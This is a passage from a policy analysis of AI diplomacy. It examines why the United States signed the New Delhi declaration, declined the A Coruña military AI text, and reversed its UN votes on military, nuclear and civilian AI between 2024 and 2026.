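The trade explanation for the American signature starts from real events. Relations between the United States and India were poor for much of 2025. *India and the United States* (Mohan, 2026) attributes this to friction over tariffs and to President Trump's involvement in the conflict between India and Pakistan that May. Within three weeks in February 2026, the two governments reached a trade framework, issued a joint statement on AI and brought India into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The declaration came out the day after the last of these steps.

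| Date | Trade and technology | Summit declarations |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2025 | | The United States stays out of the Paris statement |
| February 13, 2025 | Trump and Modi launch talks on a trade agreement | |
| August 27, 2025 | An extra 25% tariff brings the American rate on Indian goods to 50% | |
| December 12, 2025 | Pax Silica begins without India | |
| January 2026 | The American ambassador says India will receive an invitation to Pax Silica | EU officials prepare to discuss a New Delhi text |
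| February 2, 2026 | Trump announces lower tariffs on India | |
| February 6, 2026 | The two governments announce a trade framework | |
| February 10, 2026 | | A revised draft, nearly identical to the final text, reaches Brussels |
| February 20, 2026 | India joins Pax Silica and issues an AI statement with the United States | Kratsios rejects global governance; India delays publication |
| February 21, 2026 | | India publishes the declaration with the American name on it |

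The tariffs combined a 25% "reciprocal" tariff, which Trump justified by the American trade deficit, with a further 25% that he imposed because India was buying Russian oil. He announced a cut in the reciprocal rate on his social network on February 2 (ThePrint, 2026). Four days later, the American law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reported an executive order that suspended the oil tariff from February 7, with the reciprocal rate to fall to 18% "promptly".

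Under the *United States-India Joint Statement* (India's Ministry of Commerce & Industry, 2026), India would cut or remove its tariffs on all American industrial goods and many farm products. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion worth of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. In return, the United States would remove the reciprocal tariff altogether from generic medicines, gems, aircraft parts and some other goods, but only after the two countries concluded an interim agreement.

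Some of the terms concern AI. The two governments planned to trade many more graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and to cooperate on export controls. They also promised to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade, a phrase that could cover Indian rules on American AI services. But the joint statement mentions neither the coming summit nor its declaration.

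According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump removed the oil tariff because India had committed to stop buying Russian oil. He lowered the reciprocal tariff rate because India was willing to help correct the trade imbalance and to align with the United States on shared security challenges. The second reason could cover many things, but the fact sheet does not link it to an AI declaration.

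The AI statement of February 20, the India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership, was much closer to American views than the summit text. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) reproduces it. The two governments wanted to leave behind "the paralysis of fear" and pledged to adopt regulation that promotes innovation and investment. They agreed to work together on data centers, access to computing power and AI supply chains. They also described failure to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI itself, as a significant risk to the free world. Washington thus had India's support for its view of AI in a separate document and did not need to win the same language from 86 other countries.

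### What officials and analysts have linked

American officials publicly connected trade with technology. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) quotes Ambassador Sergio Gor as saying that the two countries' potential to work together runs "from the trade deal to Pax Silica to defense cooperation". His list did not include the New Delhi Declaration, and Kratsios did not mention it in his speech. The joint trade statement, the fact sheet and the bilateral AI statement do not mention it either, so the official documents of that month contain no link between the American signature and trade.

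Analysts' inferences about the bargain mostly concern India's side. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) argues that India joined that group so soon after the ambassador announced an invitation because Pax Silica concerns AI more than chips, which made an AI summit the natural place to sign. He mentions the trade deal only in passing, arguing that its strict rules on the origin of goods will help India look like a trustworthy partner. Mohan reads the February agreements as a recovery in relations that both sides needed, because India wanted computing power and investment, while the United States wanted India's engineers, its market and an alternative to Chinese suppliers. He adds that India paired its diplomacy on global AI governance with a "hard-nosed focus" on building its own capabilities through the American partnership.

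This shows that India had strong reasons in February 2026 to avoid embarrassing Washington, and that Washington had reasons to be pleasant to India. It doesn't show that the United States signed the declaration because of trade.

### Did trade produce the signature?

Trade could have influenced the US decision to sign in two ways. Washington might have used tariffs to make India drop language that US officials disliked, or it might have signed as a favor to a host that had just opened its market and joined Pax Silica.

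The timing makes it possible that the United States used tariffs to influence the text. Trump announced the tariff cut eight days before the revised draft reached Brussels, and the United States was still withholding some of the relief until the parties concluded an agreement. India's position had also changed. In Paris, ThePrint reported, Modi had called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards". A year later, his government published a declaration that does not contain the word "governance".

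But India did not need a tariff threat to know what Washington would refuse, because it had co-chaired the Paris summit, where the Americans made their objections clear. Any host that wanted the leading AI power to sign would have started by removing the UN dialogue and the language on diversity. India gave up little that it cared about, since its main theme, wider access to AI, remained in the text. India's wish for many signatories, which Vaishnaw stated openly, explains the mild wording just as well as American pressure does. It also explains why Russia and Iran could sign.

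The tariff threat was also losing force. On February 20, the day before publication, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs, as Fortune reported alongside Roy's article. Both layers of the Indian tariff rested on those emergency powers, yet India and the United States kept the summit text after the ruling. This suggests that the declaration did not depend on the tariffs, but it isn't decisive, because the wording had been fixed for ten days and the president kept other legal routes to tariffs, including the national security tariffs on metals and car parts that the framework also covers.

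A favor to the host is a more plausible explanation. It would explain why the administration signed at all, which the mildness of the text alone cannot. A government that dislikes symbolic gestures can decline to sign, and American officials had just secured the bilateral texts they wanted. Signing the summit's main document had no downside, pleased a partner, and spared India the headlines that France had suffered in 2025. The Paris case is weak evidence against this explanation. Modi co-chaired that summit too, and Trump launched trade talks with him two days after it, yet the United States did not sign to oblige him. But France was the main host, and the statement was chiefly Macron's project. ThePrint also noted that, on the day of Vance's speech, Trump had just raised tariffs on steel, which hit European exporters.

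The simplest explanation remains that the New Delhi text required nothing the administration opposed. This explains both the refusal and the signature, because nearly every feature the Americans reportedly objected to in Paris is either absent from the New Delhi text or included under another name. It assumes no hidden agreement, and it fits Kratsios's speech, in which he attacked UN forums, climate and equity but praised sovereignty, adoption and industry-led standards.

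The two explanations are compatible but not equally important. The wording was probably a precondition, since it is hard to imagine this administration endorsing the UN dialogue in return for trade concessions. Better relations with India may have given it a reason to sign a harmless text that it could otherwise have ignored. The strongest evidence that trade played a larger role would be the draft from before the February 10 revision, if it contained language on governance that American negotiators had asked to remove.

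## Military AI summits: The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The United States declined to endorse the declaration on military AI that Spain put forward at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026. Sixteen days later, India published the New Delhi declaration, which listed the United States as an endorser. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the REAIM series in 2023, and under President Biden the United States endorsed the texts of both earlier summits. The forum and the subject stayed much the same while the American president changed, so REAIM is a useful test of how much endorsement depends on the administration in office.

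| Summit | Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 or slightly more | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

### The Hague and Seoul

The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 points, most of which use verbs that commit nobody to anything, such as "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". Its firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when militaries use AI. The endorsers also invited states to write national strategies and asked companies to share good practices, as far as national security and trade secrets allow. They warned that adopting AI too late may put a country at a military disadvantage and that adopting it without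 enough testing may cause accidental harm, so they did not treat military AI mainly as something to restrain.

Military powers could easily accept such a text. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states supporting it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023).

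In Seoul, governments agreed on more definite principles. Under the Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024), responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", people keep appropriate control over the use of force, and military staff should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces. But the endorsers committed only to "further discussions" on the measures that would put these principles into effect, such as testing protocols and national oversight.

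China had endorsed the Hague text but did not endorse the Seoul one, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. China objected mainly to a passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The passage calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so it covers the systems that advise leaders as well as the decision itself. Two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China therefore probably objected to the breadth of the Seoul wording, or to the forum, rather than to the basic idea of human control.

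### The American declaration of 2023

The United States used the Hague summit to launch a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the version of that November with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop it. Its ten measures ask states to ensure that their armed forces:

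- adopt the declaration's principles, and take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences;
- minimize unintended bias and take appropriate care;
- keep data, methods and documentation open to audit by their own defense personnel;
- train the people who use AI systems or approve their use;
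- give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

The measures apply to more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll software and tools for choosing whom to promote. The drafters wrote of "unintended" bias because the measures cover such tools, and an army short of air defense officers may deliberately favor them for promotion.

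The Political Declaration is firmer than the REAIM texts in that its endorsers state that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. It is also for governments only, while REAIM includes companies, academics and campaigners. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said the declaration's value lay in letting governments discuss military uses with one another, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

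Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers of the declaration on November 1, 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 three weeks later. The South China Morning Post named Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them and noted China's absence. By late October 2024 the total was close to 60, according to a Pentagon figure in DefenseScoop (2024).

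In March 2024 delegates from 46 endorsing governments and 14 observer countries met near Washington to discuss how to carry out the measures. As Breaking Defense reported, they set up three working groups:

| Working group | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as a kill switch |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation and appropriate care |
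| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials' oversight and unintended bias |

The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice, including the AI ethics principles it had adopted during President Trump's first term. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said, "It's really important that this is not just a piece of paper."

The delegates planned to reconvene in 2025, but apparently never did. Just Security wrote that "the process stopped" with the change of administration. The Trump administration does not appear to have announced a withdrawal, so the United States still endorses a declaration it no longer promotes. No other government has taken over the process. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take on the training and advice that governments used to exchange under the declaration.

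### What the A Coruña text asks for

The organizers planned the third summit for September 2025 but postponed it to February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). They wanted to move from principles to practice. REAIM's resulting Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs and describes the daily work of armed forces in more detail than either earlier text.

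The endorsers recognize that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)" are legally and ethically responsible for what happens. Software that recommends decisions should support human judgment, not replace it. How closely a person must be involved depends on circumstances such as the operator's training and fatigue.

Clear chains of command are meant to make it possible to identify who was responsible for an operation involving AI, and the text recommends digital forensics and after-action reviews to help with this. It also recommends that militaries consider assessing a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deploying it, and that they update the assessment as the system or the threat changes. It calls for structured training for operators and their commanders, including time to become familiar with a system before they use it in operations. Other paragraphs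 recommend audit trails, incident reports and a senior official for responsible AI.

These requests vary in strength. States are to "ensure" training, but only to "encourage" clear chains of command and to "consider" risk assessments. A defense ministry could meet the last request by considering a risk assessment and deciding against it.

Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes the A Coruña document as more prescriptive than the Seoul one. That is true of procurement, training and record-keeping, but the text is weaker on the most serious subjects because the drafters left out Seoul's passage on nuclear weapons and its reference to human control over the use of force. Removing the nuclear passage also removed China's main reported objection. China still did not endorse the document in 2026, so its refusal must have had another cause, which it has not explained.

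### Counting the endorsers

At the close, 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). The figure of 85 may be slightly too high, because the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) refers to more than 80 delegations from countries and international organizations together.

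More governments joined afterwards. *Artificial Urgency* counted 39, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, counted 40 by February 26. The list on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page now has 45 names, a quarter fewer than Seoul's. It does not include the United States, China, Russia or Israel.

### Why the United States stayed out

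No government has officially explained its decision, according to *Artificial Urgency*, so the American reasons have to be inferred from what the administration did and said elsewhere. The United States sent a delegation to A Coruña, but Horowitz and Kahn write that it was much smaller than the one in Seoul. The United States then did not attend a UN exchange on military AI in June, Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

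The Pentagon had published a new AI strategy on January 9. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subheading, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and would permit the military "any lawful use" of AI. The new National Defense Strategy dismissed the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. An administration with these views had little reason to endorse even a voluntary list of practices that go beyond legal duties.

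*Artificial Urgency* offers a different explanation: the major absences "cannot be decoupled" from the move to more specific measures. This is hard to accept as the main reason for the American absence. American officials had already proposed legal reviews, training, testing and defined uses in the Political Declaration, in firmer language, and some of that material came from the first Trump administration. China had already refused the less specific Seoul text. The American government's attitude to such commitments had changed more than the commitments themselves.

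The text's references to the United Nations may also have discouraged the United States from endorsing it. In the Seoul document, governments acknowledged the American declaration by name. The A Coruña text omits it and notes, among recent developments, a UN resolution on military AI that the United States had voted against two months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defense ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports that a Spanish official called at the closing ceremony for the summit's conclusions to feed into UN debates. REAIM's organizers were openly trying to supply the UN with ideas, though REAIM is not itself the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejected in New Delhi.

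### Why other governments hesitated

The fall from 61 endorsers to 45 had causes beyond American policy. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and doubt about where it would lead, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Kahn say that a government unsure where it will stand with Washington next year might avoid statements that Washington could oppose. RSIS also cites the dispute over Greenland, which peaked in the weeks before the summit, and the momentum governments lost because of the postponement.

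The host's list gives this account some support. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the text. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, did not. But the list in Bruun and colleagues shows that all four had co-sponsored the UN resolution that Washington opposed, so they were not simply following the United States. They may have become more cautious after January. Or they may have found it easier to support a UN meeting than to accept recommendations on how their armies buy and use AI.

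The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would be better off if all of them showed restraint but fears that an adversary will not. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even if these were not legally binding. Both explanations are plausible for countries that are rearming quickly. Yet fear of falling behind did not decide the matter everywhere, since Ukraine endorsed the text in the middle of a war with Russia, and so did Finland, which has a long border with Russia.

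Some observers blamed competition from the new UN process. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. That explains the sponsors' intent, but other governments may still have seen less need to endorse a separate summit text once they had a meeting open to every UN member.

### What the Global Commission had wanted

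The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the 2023 summit, with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat (HCSS, 2024). The commission's September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, gave the organizers independent advice on how to go further. RSIS found two of its five core recommendations in the A Coruña text: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility.

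Three are missing:

- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorize the use of nuclear weapons;
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build their skills.

RSIS was not surprised by the first omission, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they manage their arsenals. Their reluctance explains the lack of a binding agreement, but not why the drafters dropped even the non-binding Seoul sentence, which the United States had accepted. RSIS thinks the other two omissions happened because governments were wary of paying for new institutions. The text still mentions regional centers, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, so it keeps part of the idea of an expert network without the center.

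The commission's secretariat, HCSS, was more positive. Its *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) cites the final document's reference to the report as proof of a direct contribution to policy. But governments only "take note of" the report there, which, as in New Delhi, does not imply support.

REAIM has no permanent mechanism, so it depends on a government volunteering to host the next summit. No host had been announced when the A Coruña meeting ended. *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (Ndege, June 2026) pointed to Kenya, which had endorsed the A Coruña text, as the next place for the discussion.

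### No way to check compliance

None of the three REAIM texts lets one government check whether another is doing what it endorsed. The Hague text does not even provide for reports. The Seoul text does use the word "verification" twice, once for engineering checks that a military carries out on its own systems and once for the use of AI to monitor arms control agreements.

The A Coruña text would at least produce audit trails, incident reports and reviews after an action, which an inspector would want to see. But it leaves these records inside each military. For other governments, it suggests sharing information on policies and oversight "where consistent with national security", and "exploring opportunities" for visits to facilities or centers of excellence. The visits come closest to a check, but a state may decline to explore them, and the text calls for them only "where feasible".

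The American declaration of 2023 has the same limit, which its drafters intended. Steene and Jenks write that its auditing measure does not require anyone outside a state's own defense establishment to be able to audit that state's systems. The promise to release "appropriate information" amounts to reporting. Each government decides what is appropriate, and no one is assigned to compare the reports. The declaration is limited partly because military systems are secret, which makes any pledge about them hard to check.

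DiNanno (2026), a Trump administration official, told senators in March that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" arms control agreements, in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. He was speaking of arms control in general. American officials have not cited the lack of verification as a reason for refusing the A Coruña text, and they did not propose adding verification to it.

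## UN votes on AI before and after the change of president

The UN General Assembly takes up some subjects every autumn and often reuses much of the previous year's text. Its AI resolutions are therefore the closest thing to a controlled comparison of American policy before and after the president changed in January 2025, because the forum stayed the same and the wording changed little. Texts on weapons and security go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to all 193 members in plenary, so one resolution can have two different counts. The counts below give votes in favor, votes against and abstentions.

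| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | November 2024 (committee): 165-2-6, US in favor | December 2025: 167-5-5, US against |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2024: 166-3-15, US not among the three against | December 2025: 164-6-7, US against |
| AI in nuclear command | No resolution | December 2025: 118-9-44, US against |
| Civilian AI | March 2024: American-led text, adopted by consensus | February 2026 (scientific panel): 117-2-2, US against |

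### The military AI resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of the REAIM summits, proposed the first resolution on military AI in autumn 2024. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favor, and the General Assembly adopted the text that December as resolution 79/239.

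The same two sponsors introduced a new version a year later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the United States voted against it this time, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. US opposition does not seem to have influenced many other states, since 167 still voted in favor.

Both resolutions made almost the same central request, which was for governments to work at every level, from national to global, on the opportunities and risks of military AI. For follow-up, the Assembly in 2024 asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, which he published in June 2025. Under the new text, resolution 80/58, states would instead meet in Geneva for three days in 2026 to discuss that report, including "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", as the UN's disarmament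 office, UNODA, quotes it. UNODA would then write a factual summary for the First Committee, but the resolution did not open negotiations.

The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia requested separate votes on individual paragraphs of this text. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the results. In the plenary, the few opponents objected more to the follow-up than to the principles. None of the first ten paragraphs put to a vote drew more than two votes against, and three of them drew none. The last four, including the one that set up the Geneva meeting, drew three or four. The tallies don't list votes by state, so the US vote on each paragraph can't be determined from them.

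### The American case against the UN

In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. It said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, and pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

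This is wrong as a description of resolution 80/58, because a three-day discussion with a factual summary does not control any country's soldiers. But the delegation was making a prediction, which is harder to dismiss. The sponsors had asked for a report in the first year and a meeting about "next steps" in the second, and governments that want binding rules hope for this kind of progression.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls threaten its work. This explanation fits the rest of the administration's policy, though the US delegation did not mention industry.

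The delegation also said that it welcomed engagement on military AI "outside the UN", but the administration's actions gave little evidence of this. Meetings under the United States' own 2023 declaration on military AI had stopped, and three months after the committee vote the administration declined to endorse the A Coruña text. So the UN's involvement was probably not the only obstacle to US support.

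The United States did not attend the Geneva meeting of June 15 to 17, 2026. Russia, which had also voted against holding it, attended and argued against any binding measure. Klare reports that the proposals ranged from a legal ban on using AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants did not agree on any of them, but most thought further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session. By not attending, the United States avoided giving the process any authority, but it also left Russia to argue against binding rules.

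### Autonomous weapons

Austria leads a separate series of Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. This series is a useful check on the explanation just given.

In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to create a new UN forum on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The forum was to hold informal talks in New York in 2025. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* says it was meant to advance slow negotiations on a treaty or other agreement. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, so the Biden administration did not vote against UN talks on a more sensitive subject than military AI in general.

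The 2025 version only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. It also called on the members of an existing weapons convention to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Burundi and Israel voted against it, though none of them had opposed the 2024 text. Seven states abstained, including China, Poland and Türkiye.

The United States opposed the 2025 text on autonomous weapons more strongly than the 2024 one, even though the 2024 text created a UN forum. The creation of a forum is therefore not enough to explain the American no. The mention of future negotiations may have contributed, but the change of administration explains more of the reversal than the change of wording does. Support for the series of resolutions has remained steady, and 163 states backed the text of autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states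 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### The weapons convention in November 2026

The 128 countries that have ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block an agreement. The United States has no such veto in the General Assembly, where it can be outvoted.

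In September 2026 an expert group under the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

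The members then held a week-long conference in Geneva that ended on November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons, and nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous ones. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia opposed this. After a night of bargaining, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

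The two opponents' shares of responsibility are less clear. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists accused both the United States and Russia, but that advocacy groups blamed years of obstruction largely on Russia. Russia has opposed the Assembly's resolutions on the subject since at least 2024, when the United States did not oppose them. The American position has thus moved closer to Russia's.

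UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, since the Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. The United States let the compromise pass when it could have blocked it. It is willing to take part in UN-backed talks on AI weapons where it holds a veto, but it votes against similar work in the Assembly, where it has none. This suggests that the administration cares about who controls the process as well as what the process might produce. The veto also makes the fear expressed in the American explanation of vote less convincing, at least for weapons. A long series of UN resolutions and meetings did lead to a demand for binding rules, but the demand failed in a forum where two military powers could refuse it.

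### AI in nuclear command

In 2025, Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Under the resolution, "human control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI, must continue until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

There is no earlier vote to compare this one with, and a Democratic president might well have opposed the text too. Britain and France, close US allies that had supported the general resolution on military AI, voted against this one alongside the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. The only opponents without nuclear weapons were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Britain, France and the United States also explained their vote jointly, as they did on several other nuclear texts that year.

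Not all of these governments object to human control itself. In 2024 President Biden agreed with President Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement covered only that decision, while the resolution covers whole networks of sensors, computers and communications. The resolution also links human control to the abolition of nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states regularly resist in Assembly votes. The American vote on this resolution is therefore weaker evidence about AI policy than the other two votes.

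### From leading a consensus to voting alone

The reversal is even clearer on civilian AI. On March 21, 2024, the Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, a Biden administration proposal on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. It passed by consensus, according to the Chinese news report *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026). The administration also backed a proposal from China, its main rival, on closing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries, which the Assembly adopted that July. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI.

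Unlike those two resolutions, one the General Assembly adopted in August 2025 created institutions, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Trump administration, then seven months into its term, let it pass without a vote. That is weak evidence of support, but it shows that having a Republican president did not guarantee a US vote against the resolution.

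The administration voted no in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to a Russian member. The vote came a week after the A Coruña summit and nine days before India published the New Delhi declaration, which listed the United States as a signatory.

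Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's members had not been selected transparently. The UN partly answered the complaint about selection. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese experts. The panel assesses AI's effects and cannot make rules, so the American objection about authority makes more sense if one assumes that an official scientific assessment will later become the basis for rules. President Trump's first administration had a similar worry about the Global Partnership on AI, and joined only after the partnership's role had narrowed.

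### The divided vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to November 25, but Kommersant's report appeared while it was still the evening of November 24 in New York. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

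According to EconoTimes, the draft would endorse the UN as a convener of talks on civilian AI and support the panel and the Global Dialogue. It also says human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said its supporters wanted a digital future without the dictates of certain states and corporations.

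This time many other countries joined the United States in opposing Russia's draft, but for different reasons. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. America's European allies had voted for the scientific panel nine months earlier, so their opposition to Russia's draft did not mean they had adopted the American view of the UN.

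The episode gives some support to Washington's warning about authoritarian influence. A UN committee passed a text from Russia and North Korea over the objections of most rich democracies, with votes from well under half the UN's members. Yet many of the countries that voted for it had their own reasons. Cuba argued that developing countries need a real part in setting the rules for AI, and Mexico voted yes while insisting that states respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

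### Opposition beyond AI

The American votes on AI are also part of a wider turn against UN texts. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a draft on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 to 1, with only the United States opposed. The committee had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report. In the same Second Committee session as the Russian AI draft, the United States voted against a text on trade and said it could not support one on sand and dust storms because that text mentioned meetings in Tehran.

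A general dislike of the UN could therefore explain part of what looks like AI policy, but not all of it. In the 2025 statement that rejected the military AI resolution, the American delegation said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a cybersecurity resolution that supports a permanent UN mechanism for discussing the subject. Although it objected to passages on gender and the UN's development goals and worried about the cost, the administration accepted a UN process on cybersecurity while rejecting a three-day meeting on military AI.

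## Declarations built on access to American technology

The State Department launched its own AI declaration in December 2025, the same month the United States voted against three UN resolutions on military uses of AI. The department led two more declarations in 2026, and in June of that year President Trump joined the other G7 leaders in a statement with a paragraph on frontier models. None of these texts limits what AI developers may do. The three American-led declarations are about who supplies the technology, who may have it and how to keep it from rivals.

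| Date | Text | Who joined | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | Seven countries at first; 20 countries and the EU by late June 2026 | Supply chains for AI, and access for trusted partners |
| June 17, 2026 | G7 growth statement | The G7 leaders, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | The world economy, with one paragraph on frontier AI |
| June 25, 2026 | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | 35 countries | Regulation that favors innovation, and joint exports |
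| November 15, 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries | Protection of technologies and infrastructure |

### The Pax Silica Declaration

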